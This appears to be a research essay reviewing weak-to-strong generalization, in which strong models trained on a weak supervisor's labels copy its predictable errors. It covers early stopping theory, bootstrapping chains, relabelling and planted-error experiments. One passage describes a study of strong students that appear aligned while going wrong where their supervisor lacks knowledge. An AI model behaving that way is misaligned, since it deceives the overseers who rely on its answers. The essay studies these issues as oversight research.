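If the weak label on a question is wrong with probability *e*, a student that switches from the true answer to the opposite one changes its expected agreement with the label by 2*e* − 1. This change is positive when *e* is above one half, so on questions the supervisor usually gets wrong, switching to the wrong answer raises the expected validation score, just as it lowers the expected training loss.

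A few reliable labels would help a lot here. If people correctly labeled 50 of the held-out questions, about 10 of them would be long, and the student's accuracy on those would drop sharply enough to notice between the second and third stages. Rare errors are harder to catch this way. If an error affects 1% of questions, a sample of 50 would contain no example of it about 60% of the time. For tasks that people can't judge, there may be no reliable labels to collect.

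### A proof that correct labels can win early

Theory can show when a student learns the task before its supervisor's errors. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study a simplified image task in which each input has three patches in random order. Two patches contain signals that depend on the label, and the third contains random noise. Some signals are easy to learn and others are hard. In their illustration, a dog's face is an easy signal and its tail is a hard one, because the tail is small or appears in few pictures. An input may have two easy signals, two hard ones, or one of each.

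The supervisor is a linear network that scores each patch and adds up the scores. This works for easy signals, but a hard signal can appear as either a vector or its negative, with the same label. A linear score that is positive for one is equally negative for the other, so the two cancel out over the dataset. The supervisor is therefore right on nearly every input with an easy signal and can only guess on inputs without one. The student is a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It can use separate filters for the vector and its negative, so it can represent the task perfectly.

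Oh and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.6 that a student with plenty of weakly labelled data will, with high probability, predict the true label for every training example at some point early in training. At that point it fits all the correct weak labels and none of the flipped ones, and its error on new examples is close to zero.

The student is slow to learn the flipped labels because they sit almost entirely on inputs with only hard signals, and the same hard signals also appear next to easy ones, where the supervisor labels them correctly. With the proportions in the paper's simulation, 1,000 inputs include 400 with only easy signals, 300 with one easy and one hard signal, and 300 with only hard signals. The mixed inputs supply 300 hard patches with correct labels. The hard-only inputs have two hard patches each, and half of these inputs are labeled correctly, so they add 300 patches with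 correct labels and 300 with flipped ones. These figures imply totals of 600 hard patches with the correct label and 300 with the wrong one, so early training pushes the student towards the truth on hard signals. To fit the flipped labels as well, the student must use the noise, which is different in every input. With enough data, it learns the recurring signals faster than it memorizes the noise.

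Oh and colleagues confirmed the early success in a simulation with 20,000 weakly labelled examples. The supervisor was 85% accurate, and the student reached almost 100% before its accuracy fell with further training. In such experiments, accuracy often ended at about the supervisor's level or lower. They have no proof of this later decline, but they offer an explanation. Cross-entropy gives little weight to examples the student already fits, so once it fits the correct labels, the flipped labels dominate the updates. The student then starts to unlearn the hard signals.

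There may be a second reason for the decline. In this model the supervisor's guesses follow a rule. When an input has a hard signal and its negative, the two cancel and the guess depends entirely on how the noise lines up with the supervisor's weights. The student can represent this rule exactly, because ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*. It can therefore learn the errors, but only slowly, since the rule is spread over noise in 2,000 dimensions. If the student fully learned the rule, it would match 100% of held-out weak labels, compared with about 85% when it was almost perfectly accurate, so weak-label stopping would choose the worse student. This is reasoning from the paper's set-up, not one of its results. The theorem proves that a good stopping time exists, but it doesn't give a way to find it from the weak labels.

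Early stopping isn't always necessary in this model. Without it, a student trained on 2,000 examples ended up more accurate than its supervisor, while one trained on 75 fitted every weak label but did no better than its supervisor on new inputs. Oh and colleagues found a similar pattern with pairs of handwritten digits, where the task is to say whether both digits are even or both odd. They made the digits 4 through 9 hard signals by dimming them to 2% of their brightness, framed each image with noise, and trained for 300 epochs.

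| Weakly labelled examples | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% | +0.69 |

The gain rises and then shrinks as the number of weak labels grows, which fits the evidence that students imitate their supervisor more closely when they have more data. But student accuracy had a standard deviation of between 1 and 4 points over five runs, so the evidence for the decline is only suggestive.

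### Stopping times in random feature networks

A second line of theory studies early stopping without memorization. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The supervisor has few units and the student has many. The student trains on the supervisor's answers over the entire distribution of inputs, not a sample, so it has no particular examples to memorize. With unlimited training it would reproduce its supervisor exactly, so all of its advantage comes from stopping early.

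The mathematics here is unusually transparent. The supervisor's answers break down into components, and the student learns each one at its own rate *ψ*. After training for time *t*, it has learned a share

1 − *e*^(−*ψt*)

of that component (here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, not an error rate). Early stopping helps if the truth lies in the fast components and the supervisor's errors in the slow ones.

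An invented example with two components, the truth and an unrelated error, shows how much depends on the order in which a student learns them. The supervisor has learned the truth completely but adds the error, which gives it a squared error of 0.3. A student that has learned nothing has a squared error of 1. The student learns one component at a rate of 1 and the other at a rate of 0.01.

| Time | Student's error if the truth is the fast component | Student's error if the supervisor's error is the fast component |
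|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.0008 | 1.20 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A student that learns the truth before its supervisor's error has almost none of that error if training stops at time 5. If it learns the error first, it does not outperform the supervisor at any stopping time, and stopping at time 5 is worse than not training it at all.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out the range of useful stopping times. They describe the true answer as a sum of patterns on a high-dimensional sphere, where patterns of higher degree vary more finely. The student learns low degrees first, while the supervisor's errors are concentrated near the highest degrees the supervisor can learn. The student should therefore train long enough to learn every degree in the true answer,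 but stop before it reaches the supervisor's limit. If the true answer has a single degree, well within the supervisor's capacity, stopping at the right time gives the student an error of the order of the supervisor's error squared. For example, a supervisor error of 0.01 would become a student error of something like 0.0001. They also prove that no stopping time can do better than the square.

Early stopping is less effective when the correct answer mixes components of different degrees. Oliveira and Paquette construct a case with a large degree-two component and a tiny degree-four one, both within the supervisor's capacity. By the time the student has learned the tiny component, it has also begun to copy the supervisor's error on the large one. It still improves on its supervisor, but by less than it could on either component alone. In another case, the degree-four component is beyond the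 supervisor's capacity, and even the best stopping time reduces the error by at most a constant factor.

With early stopping, the student can suppress the part of the supervisor's error that would change if the supervisor had drawn different random units, but it can't recover anything that every supervisor of that size would miss. If most human mistakes are shared in this way, early stopping might do little about them.

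Medvedev and colleagues prove a related limit for a much broader class of models, including students with pretrained features. In these models the student's error can approach zero only if the supervisor's does, so a student can't get a small error from a supervisor that is barely better than chance. Random label errors are different, because a student with unlimited data can average them out even when nearly half the labels are wrong. Oh and colleagues, by contrast, got an almost perfect student from a supervisor that was wrong 15% of the time, probably because their student trains its first layer and so learns new features, which the random feature model rules out.

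It is unclear how far these results carry over to language models. Oliveira and Paquette assume an infinitely wide student. Their results for ReLU networks also depend on an unproved assumption that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, although their simulations match the formulas closely.

### When the errors come first

The idea that networks learn the truth before the mistakes is older than weak-to-strong research. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that an image classifier first predicts the true labels even for many mislabeled examples, then memorizes the wrong labels. The paper proves that both phases occur even in simple linear models when the data have many dimensions. To prevent memorization, it adds a loss term with targets estimated from the model's own outputs, similar to the auxiliary confidence loss.

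Those results were encouraging for early stopping, but they concern errors that a network has to memorize one by one. Burns and colleagues point out that the errors they study depend on the input and are harder to deal with than those in most work on label noise. If such errors follow a simple enough pattern, the student may learn them very early.

Research on spurious correlations has often found that when a simple cue, such as the background of a picture, predicts the label for most training examples, networks tend to learn it before the harder features that define the class. If a supervisor's errors follow such a cue, the usual order reverses and the student learns the errors before the truths, as in the right-hand column of the last table. Question length is plausibly such a cue, and students overfit faster when their supervisor's errors depend on it.

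The theorem of Oh and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that signals easy for the student are also easy for the supervisor, which labels them correctly and errs only on inputs with only hard signals. This assumption is reasonable when a small network supervises a larger one of a similar kind. It is less obviously true of a tired human rater who prefers long or confident answers, since a language model can probably detect length and confidence with little training.

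The rise and fall in accuracy in the OpenAI experiments suggests that those students learned much of the task before some of the errors. But we can't tell from the curves how many errors the students learned at the start. If a student picks up a length rule in its first few hundred steps, its accuracy may still rise steadily as it learns the rest of the task, and never fall. So the 15 points gained by stopping at the best moment on the NLP tasks reflect only the errors the students learned late.

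A student that has copied errors may still represent the right answers internally. On a subset of the NLP tasks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train linear probes on the largest model's activations. The probes averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after it had been finetuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on true labels. Finetuning on weak labels made the right answers easier to extract with a probe, although the finetuned model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's. Early stopping can't extract this internal information, and the probes needed true labels to do so.

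A developer without true labels might instead find a good stopping time on tasks that people can check and reuse it on tasks that they can't. This may fail, because in the random feature results the right stopping time depends on the answer the student is trying to learn. A time that suits simple, checkable questions could be too early for harder ones, but training longer gives the student more time to learn its supervisor's errors.

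## Bootstrapping through intermediate models and repeated relabelling

Bootstrapping and relabelling, unlike early stopping, replace the weak labels with labels from a model that has already learned from the weak supervisor, in the hope that the new labels contain fewer mistakes. But the mistakes that remain may be easier for the next student to copy than the ones that were removed.

### The chess experiment

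Bootstrapping is an old idea in alignment research. People would first align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to align a more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested this on chess puzzles with four pretrained models of increasing size:

1. The smallest model trains on correct moves, then labels 50,000 new puzzles with its most probable move.
2. A slightly larger model trains on those labels, then labels another 50,000 new puzzles.
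3. A third model, larger again, does the same.
4. The largest model trains on the third model's labels. It never sees the correct moves or the original supervisor's labels.

The new puzzles probably matter because a model trained for several epochs may memorize some wrong moves and could pass them on if it relabelled the same puzzles.

Students' accuracy levelled off with naive finetuning as the gap to the supervisor widened, but kept rising with student size when bootstrapping was used. PGR improved most for the larger students. The bootstrapping chain used three sets of weakly labelled puzzles, while the single step used one, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

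In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping improved results only slightly on the NLP tasks and not at all on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues saw a clear reason to replace one large step with several small ones only on chess, because it was the only setting where naive PGR fell as the size gap widened.

This explanation is incomplete, because a chain would still beat a single step if PGR were constant. Suppose a supervisor is 60% accurate, three larger models have ceilings of 65%, 70% and 75%, and each step recovers 10% of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its student's ceiling. The chain ends at 62.8%, while a single step to the largest model reaches only 61.5%. This is my own reasoning, not a published result. If bootstrapping did nothing for reward modeling, the later steps must have recovered a smaller share of the gap than the first. That would happen if the first student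 dropped the errors that are hard to copy and passed on the ones that are easy to copy.

### What a chain does to each kind of error

A student with enough data can average out random errors at the first step, so later steps have none left to remove. Learnable errors fade more slowly. If each student inherits a share *r* of them, a share *r*^*k* remains after *k* steps.

The table compares three small steps at *r* = 0.9 with one large step at *r* = 0.7. These values are illustrative because no experiment has measured them. The supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, with half of its errors random and half learnable, and the students add no errors of their own.

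| Model | Random errors | Learnable errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| After one small step | 0% | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| After two small steps | 0% | 12.2% | 87.8% |
| After three small steps | 0% | 10.9% | 89.1% |
| After one large step | 0% | 10.5% | 89.5% |

The chain keeps 73% of the learnable errors and the single step keeps 70%, so the two intermediate models make the result slightly worse here. The chain would keep fewer errors than the single step if *r* for each small step were below 0.888, the cube root of 0.7. Students agree more with supervisors close to their own size, so *r* is probably higher for small steps than for large ones, and a chain loses some of the protection that a wide gap provides.

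A constant *r* also slightly overstates how much error the chain removes. If students always copy half of the learnable errors and copy the other half 80% of the time, they inherit 90% at the first step. After three steps 76% remain, rather than the 73% that a constant *r* of 0.9 would give, because the surviving errors are increasingly the ones students copy most readily.

Where labels are wrong more often than right, a chain can even multiply the errors. Imagine a student that answers each question with the majority of five labels on similar questions, whose errors are independent. If 45% of the labels are wrong, successive students are wrong 41%, 33% and 20% of the time. If 55% are wrong, the figures are 59%, 67% and 80%. (This too is a calculation from an invented example.)

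On chess, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, yet a chain of intermediate models still helped, perhaps because chess offers many wrong moves. A student that avoids its supervisor's mistake on a yes/no question must be right, but in chess it can still choose a different bad move. A large student of a very weak supervisor may make many such new mistakes, and better labels from an intermediate model could reduce them.

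### Later tests of chains

The most recent test contradicts the chess result. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and trains on the probabilities that its supervisor gives to each token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers first improved a half-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They then used it to supervise larger students, either directly or through a chain in which the best version of each student taught the next.

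Every chain had a lower peak score than direct training from the smallest model. The 3-billion-parameter student reached 60.4% with a chain and 61.4% without one, and the 14-billion-parameter student reached 76.8% with a chain and 77.7% without one. Longer chains did slightly worse than shorter ones. A second training objective, which rewards students for following the change that training made to the supervisor, gave the same ordering. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they are in the same direction for all eight chains. The scores also rely on ground-truth stopping to pick each student's best version, so a chain might do even worse without it.

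An intermediate model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 53.0% after learning from the smallest one, which scored 39.8%. But its own 3-billion-parameter student peaked lower than the student that learned directly from the smallest model. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may narrow what the next one can inherit from the original expert, and warn that chains may amplify a supervisor's defects even when accuracy improves at first. Their results fit the idea that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its remaining errors are easy to copy, though the researchers did not sort the errors by type.

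*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports a more favourable result. It tests whether a strong student appears to behave well while going wrong in cases its supervisor knows nothing about, which the paper calls deception. Adding one intermediate model improved a Mistral student with 7 billion parameters and consistently lowered its deception score. The paper tentatively suggests that the intermediate model knows some of the cases the weak supervisor does not. A chain of models may therefore help with gaps in a supervisor's knowledge, even if it does little about predictable errors.

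No published experiment appears to have planted a systematic error in a weak supervisor and followed it through a chain of models. The nearest test used errors that weak models made naturally. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024), small models were asked to answer questions in the voice of a pirate. Their answers usually had the right style but contained factual errors. One model, for example, named John Wayne as the star of a film that starred Paul Newman. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on these answers and then supervised GPT-4o mini.

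The researchers compared this chain with label refinement, in which the strong model sees some weakly labelled examples in its prompt and writes new answers for the student to train on. GPT-4o scored the final students from 1 to 10 on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Weak supervisor | Chain: accuracy | Chain: style | Refinement: accuracy | Refinement: style |
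|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.79 | 8.42 | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.29 | 8.47 | 7.07 | 7.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.12 | 7.87 | 7.07 | 7.85 |
| Falcon 7B | 2.88 | 4.49 | 7.58 | 5.70 |

Somerstep and colleagues found that the chain gave some protection against lost accuracy but let through too much corruption. The test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions, so the students can't simply have repeated particular false facts. They seem to have learned a more general habit of answering badly, which would persist fairly easily when the supervisor changed.

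This still doesn't show what happens to one known, predictable error. To measure *r*, a researcher could make the first supervisor mislabel every long question, then count how many of those errors each later model repeats.

### When the student relabels its own data

EleutherAI tried a simpler procedure with no intermediate model sizes. After the Llama 3 student had learned from the weak labels, it relabelled its own training set, and EleutherAI trained a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on the new labels. Two rounds of this relabelling gave no consistent improvement over the original student across 21 datasets.

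The method had a reasonable motivation. If the first student is more accurate than its supervisor on the training set, the second student can train on better labels than the first did. A second student that copied those labels perfectly would do no worse than the first, and one that copied them less closely might avoid some of the first student's errors.

But a fresh copy of the same model can presumably represent whatever errors the first copy learned, so *r* may be close to 1. The first student also relabelled examples it had already trained on, so any wrong labels it had memorized would go back into the data. Early stopping would have limited only the memorization problem.

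EleutherAI also took new labels from probes of the strong model's activations. One kind of probe chose each label by a majority vote among the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. Students trained on the probes' labels did worse than students trained the ordinary weak-to-strong way. Such a vote should remove most random errors, so random errors were probably not the main obstacle, unless questions with similar activations often had different answers.

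Further rounds of relabelling could be risky. EleutherAI expects that, after many rounds, the student might converge to whatever function is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task. The original labels have some connection to the task, and each round weakens it. The confidence loss also trains a student on its own answers, but it keeps the weak labels in the target throughout.

### Why refining labels may leave errors behind

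Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether these methods' errors would disappear with unlimited data. They assume that a model answers by drawing on one of several hidden "concepts", such as a pirate persona or an ordinary one. The untrained strong model gives good answers within each concept but uses the concepts in the wrong proportions. The weak supervisor has the right proportions, but its answers within each concept are biased. The ideal student would combine the supervisor's proportions with the strong model's answers.

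The paper models brief training on weak labels as a compromise between those labels and the strong model's original answers. In the regression case, where answers are numbers, the student converges to a blend of the two. In an invented example where the correct answer is 10, the strong model's original answer is 4 and the weak label is 7, no blend exceeds 7, however much data the student has. If one of the two were too high and the other too low, some blend would be correct, but identifying it would require knowing the correct answer.

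The same reasoning suggests a drawback of bootstrapping that the inheritance formula doesn't show. Suppose every student gives its supervisor's answer a weight of 0.9 and its own original answer a weight of 0.1. If the first supervisor's answer is 7 and every student's original answer is 4, one step gives 6.7 and three steps give 6.2. The chain reduces the influence of what the supervisor got right as well as the influence of its errors. Larger models with better original answers could offset this loss.

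Refinement avoids the supervisor's factual errors because the strong model writes the new answers itself, but the model must still infer the right concept from imperfect examples. If it is meant to answer like a pirate but does so only 95% of the time, 5% of the new labels have the wrong style, and collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't change that share. Somerstep and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, though it can be small. Under stronger assumptions, they proved in 2024 that it shrinks exponentially as the number of examples in the prompt grows.

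In their 2025 paper, Somerstep and colleagues instead identify the concepts explicitly. They estimate the concepts separately in the strong model's answers and in the weak labels. They then match the two sets by similarity and combine the strong model's version of each concept with the supervisor's proportions. They prove that this method approaches the correct answer as the data grow, provided the statistical model is right and the matching succeeds.

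The guarantee may require a great deal of data. For one family of regression models, the bound on the error shrinks with the eighth root of the sample size, which implies that halving the bound takes 256 times as many examples. The paper's rates for more favourable cases imply 4 or 16 times as many. The method also needs samples from both models, and the data must be able to separate the concepts. The paper describes the method as an idealized procedure that may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

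In a small test with personas, the researchers grouped GPT-4o mini's own answers into clusters, chose the cluster closest to the weak labels, and finetuned the model on it. This transferred the persona without reducing accuracy. Direct training on the weak labels lowered accuracy, and refinement preserved accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. The task suited the method because the strong model could already produce the desired answers, and the weak labels were needed only to select them.

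Predictable errors could still make the selection fail. The proof assumes that the supervisor's biased version of each concept is closer to the correct concept than to any other. But a strong model may also be able to simulate a mistaken person's answers. If the weak labels most resemble those answers, the matching step would choose the human simulator over the correct concept.

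## Tests with errors made easy or hard to predict

Researchers can test how much predictability matters by planting errors of a known kind in the weak labels. Burns and colleagues did this in an appendix to their 2023 paper, and their three small experiments are still the most direct evidence on the question. Two of them compared labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. In the other, the student could copy the supervisor's answers just by reading them.

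Burns and colleagues suspected that their main results were too optimistic, since a superhuman model might copy people's mistakes more easily than their student models copied a small model's. Distillation studies from 2018 and 2021 had already found that networks can struggle to fit another network's predictions even when they have the capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues conjectured that if two models are equally good at a task, the better imitator will generalize worse from weak labels. They tested this only indirectly, because their experiments varied the errors and the prompts rather than comparing two such models.

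### A supervisor the student can reproduce exactly

The simplest experiment used linear probes on SciQ, a set of science questions. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its activations as a long list of numbers, or features, for each question. A probe multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to reach an answer. The supervisor could use only the first few features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore copy its supervisor perfectly by using the same weights for those few features and setting the rest to zero.

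Burns and colleagues trained supervisors that used 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features. Each supervisor learned from 10,000 examples and then gave hard labels to another 13,000, on which the student trained. The student barely improved on its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it was copying errors. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

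Copying won because the weak labels come from a linear rule, so some setting of the student's weights fits all 13,000 of them. Probably no setting fits the true answers as well, because some of those depend on things a linear probe can't detect.

For comparison, Burns and colleagues took the true labels and flipped some at random, until they were exactly as accurate as each supervisor's labels had been. The accuracies ran from 57.6% to 84.5%. This time the student became substantially more accurate than its labels, provided it had enough data. It needs a lot when the labels are poor. As a rough guide, the evidence in each label shrinks with the square of (1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the share flipped. By that measure, 13,000 labels with 57.6% accuracy are worth about 300 correct ones, and 13,000 with 84.5% accuracy are worth about 6,200. (This is reasoning, not a published result.)

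The researchers then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The student reproduced the supervisor's own mistakes but not the random flips, so its accuracy roughly matched the supervisor's before the flips.

That result suggests that a student with a PGR of 0.2 or even 0.4 on an ordinary task may only have averaged out the unpredictable part of its supervisor's errors. The 300-feature supervisor was probably 80.3% accurate, the fourth of the five accuracies that Burns and colleagues list. If noise flips 10% of its labels, their accuracy drops to 74.2%. Suppose the ceiling is 90%. A student that reaches 80.3% then has a PGR of 0.38, measured from the noisy labels, even though it has corrected none of the learnable errors. (The ceiling is invented and the calculation is mine.)

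Burns and colleagues found that linear probes and full finetuning gave similar patterns of weak-to-strong generalization on a subset of their NLP tasks, which is some evidence that results from probes carry over to language models. But a pretrained language model may already tend towards the truth, whereas a probe has no answers of its own before training. Confidence losses, early stopping and bootstrapping depend on that tendency.

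The experiment also tested only ordinary training. Burns and colleagues saw early positive results from both the confidence loss and bootstrapping on linear probes, but don't report trying either against a supervisor that the student could reproduce exactly. Bootstrapping would be easy to test here. A 10-feature probe could supervise a 30-feature probe, which could supervise a 100-feature probe, and so on. Each student could reproduce its supervisor, so I expect the original errors would reach the end of the chain almost unchanged.

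### Six label sets with the same accuracy

In the next experiment, Burns and colleagues finetuned language models on three of the NLP datasets. They made six sets of weak labels for each dataset, all with the error rate of a real weak model. One set came from the weak model itself. For the others they started with the true labels and flipped some of them:

- **Random questions.** Nothing in the input predicts these errors.
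- **The longest prompts, or the shortest**, measured in characters. These two sets have errors that follow a simple visible rule. Having both helps, because length may be tied to difficulty. The researchers noticed elsewhere that GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, though small models may find them easier because they supply more context.
- **Questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident.** To copy a flipped label the student has to know the right answer, and here it often doesn't.
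- **Questions on which the ceiling model was most confidently right.** This is the adversarial case, in which the labels contradict what a strong model knows best.

The researchers write that generalization varied "wildly" between the sets. They say it is good when errors are random, but they show PGR in charts and don't give values in the text. All six sets were equally accurate, so the differences must come from something other than the error rate.

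The course of training also varied with the type of error. With the real weak model's errors, students often spent an initial period learning the task before they began to copy the mistakes, and the confidence loss reduced this later copying. With errors on the longest prompts, Burns and colleagues saw students overfit much faster. With other errors, such as random ones, generalization often improved throughout training.

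This speed matters because early stopping and the confidence loss may act too late to protect a student that learns a rule very quickly. The researchers describe the difference from their training curves but don't give its size in steps, so we can't tell whether the student learned the length errors before the confidence loss's warm-up ended.

Some of the variation in PGR would appear even if students were equally good at finding every pattern. Take 100 questions, a supervisor that is right on 70, and a student that would get 90 right if it ignored the pattern in the errors. The table shows what happens if it instead reverses its answers wherever the labels are wrong. It assumes that the student's own 10 mistakes are spread evenly over prompt lengths, and that all 10 fall among the 30 questions it is least sure of. (These figures are reasoning, not measurements.)

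| Where the labels are wrong | Extra agreement with the labels from reversing | Accuracy after reversing | PGR after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | No pattern to follow | – | – |
| Longest (or shortest) prompts | 24 points | 66% | −0.2 |
| Where the ceiling model is least sure | 10 points | 80% | 0.5 |
| Where the ceiling model is confidently right | 30 points | 60% | −0.5 |

A student that doesn't reverse anything has a PGR of 1 in every row. Errors on uncertain questions do the least harm, partly because the student would have missed some of those questions anyway. In theory, errors on the most obvious questions offer the largest reward for copying and do the most harm. But to copy them, the student must detect when it is certain, which may be harder to learn than a pattern based on length, so these errors may not do the most harm in practice.

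The length errors are easy to learn, but other errors could be easier. On a long prompt the label is the opposite of the truth, so the student has to work out the right answer, notice the length and give the other answer. If a rater instead approved every long reply, the student could follow that simpler rule without knowing anything about the task, and might learn it faster.

The comparison with the real weak model also has a small confound. The weak model's labels were soft, while labels made by flipping true ones are presumably hard and so assign full confidence even to wrong answers. This matters most for the confidence loss, which had enough weight to counteract hard labels only in the largest students. Comparing the artificial sets with each other avoids the problem.

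### The supervisor's answer in every prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor's answers trivial to predict by adding the weak label to every prompt, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same text with "incorrect". A student that repeats "correct" or "incorrect" from the prompt matches its supervisor every time.

They ran this on nine NLP datasets and reported the average PGR. The last column and the bottom row are my arithmetic.

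| | Original tasks | Weak label in the prompt | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 | 1% |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 | 6% |
| Gain from the confidence loss | about 0.6 | 0.044 | 7% |

With naive training, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was almost exactly zero with hardly any spread, so students ended up as accurate as their supervisors. The confidence loss's advantage shrank by about 93%.

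Even the remaining 7% is uncertain, because the true average benefit could be zero. The paper reports an average PGR of 0.046 ± 0.108 but doesn't specify whether ±0.108 is a standard deviation across tasks or a standard error of the average. If it is a standard deviation, the standard error over nine tasks is 0.036, and the average is 1.3 standard errors above zero. If it is a standard error, the average is about 0.4 standard errors above zero. The nine PGRs also add up to only 0.41, so two tasks with a PGR of 0.2 could account for nearly all of the total.

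The confidence loss can do very little here, because a student that copies the prompt from the start has no disagreements with its supervisor for the loss to preserve.

### Can the confidence loss help when copying is easy?

In the main text, Burns and colleagues say that the confidence loss "can help" even when errors are easy to imitate. This is fair if taken literally, because in the prompt experiment the loss beat naive finetuning on average and achieved what they call non-trivial generalization on several tasks. But it is a weak claim, and a reader who saw only that sentence might not guess that the average gain had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.044. I wouldn't count on the loss for a new task of this kind, especially without true labels to show whether it had helped.

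It is also unclear whether the remaining gains came from the student detecting its supervisor's errors. Some or all of them may have come from the balanced threshold, which can fix some mistakes when a supervisor assigns the label "correct" too often. Running the same experiment with a fixed threshold would show how much the balanced threshold contributes.

Labels on which the supervisor was nearly undecided could be another source. The prompt gives the weak label as a plain word, but the NLP experiments normally trained on soft labels. If the supervisor gives "correct" a probability of 0.52, the prompt still gives the label as "correct", while the training target is only 0.52. If the student leans towards "incorrect" and the confidence loss puts a weight of 0.75 on the student's answer, the mixed target falls to 0.13 and the student can keep that answer. This would be a real benefit of the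 confidence loss, but one confined to the supervisor's least confident errors.

Stronger regularization did little in the main experiments, but Burns and colleagues point out that it could matter more where a student fits the weak labels well. That seems right for errors with a complicated pattern. Regularization seems less promising for the prompt experiment, because copying a word from the prompt probably takes only a small change to the model, which a penalty on large changes would do little to prevent.

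The bigger problem with using this experiment to judge the remedies is that it makes correct labels as easy to copy as wrong ones. In ordinary training, the student has to use what it knows about the task to match a correct label. With the label in the prompt, it never needs that knowledge. The near-zero PGR could therefore mean that the student copied some bad labels despite knowing better, or that training never led it to use its knowledge. The length-based labels are more informative here because the student still has to know the answers to the questions.

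A more revealing experiment would put a meaningless marker on some questions and vary how often the supervisor is wrong when the marker appears. A student with plenty of data should start to reverse its answers on marked questions once that rate passes one half. Researchers could then add the confidence loss, or bootstrap by passing the labels through a chain of models, to see whether either changes the error rate at which the reversal starts. Removing the marker at test time would help show whether the student had kept its knowledge of the task.

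None of the three experiments tested bootstrapping or gave a separate result for early stopping. Keeping the version that best matches held-out weak labels could hardly help in the prompt experiment, because a model that copied the weak supervisor perfectly, including its errors, would match those labels best.

### What later work adds

No published study appears to have repeated these experiments on open models. The replication in EleutherAI's *weak to strong* used the errors a small model made naturally and did not vary their structure. But there is some theory and indirect evidence.

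*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) explains this pattern by arguing that a student improves on its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. For example, if a student has to treat similar questions alike, and one question has a wrong label while its three closest neighbours have correct ones, copying the mistake gains the student one match and loses it three. If the neighbours are wrong in the same way, the student can copy the mistake without losing any matches. Copying a randomly flipped label usually loses matches, but the student could copy the SciQ supervisors' errors without losing any, because it could reproduce the whole rule.

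The same paper stresses that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student and its training as well as the labels. It describes a model that fits the weak labels exactly and guesses on inputs the supervisor left unlabelled. This model has the lowest possible training error but shows no weak-to-strong generalization, so a low training loss on weak labels is not in itself evidence of it.

Another line of work looks at what the student knows before training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after learning from a supervisor with 70%, and approaches the puzzle through complementary knowledge, meaning that each model knows things the other doesn't. The overlap makes a large difference. If the student is right only where the supervisor is also right, their combined knowledge covers 70% of the questions.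 If their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 88%. (The two coverage figures are my calculation.)

The paper measures how similar supervisor and student are before training and tests whether that similarity predicts the later gain, using 12 pairs of models and 15 NLP tasks. This is a useful extension because it deals with naturally occurring errors, but similarity doesn't measure how predictable those errors are. A student might answer every long question correctly before training, while its supervisor gets them all wrong. The two would look usefully different, but the student could still learn to get long questions wrong and lose its advantage. Every student is also trained with the confidence loss, so the design can't show whether that loss protects against such errors better than naive finetuning.

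Some methods for cleaning weak labels depend on the errors being hard to predict, though this assumption is usually unstated. EleutherAI trained probes on the strong model's activations, dropped the roughly 10% of examples where the probe disagreed most with the weak label, and trained the student on the rest. This did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training. Such a filter removes labels that look out of place among similar examples, so it should catch isolated mistakes. Errors with a clear pattern are more likely to pass because the probe learns the pattern.

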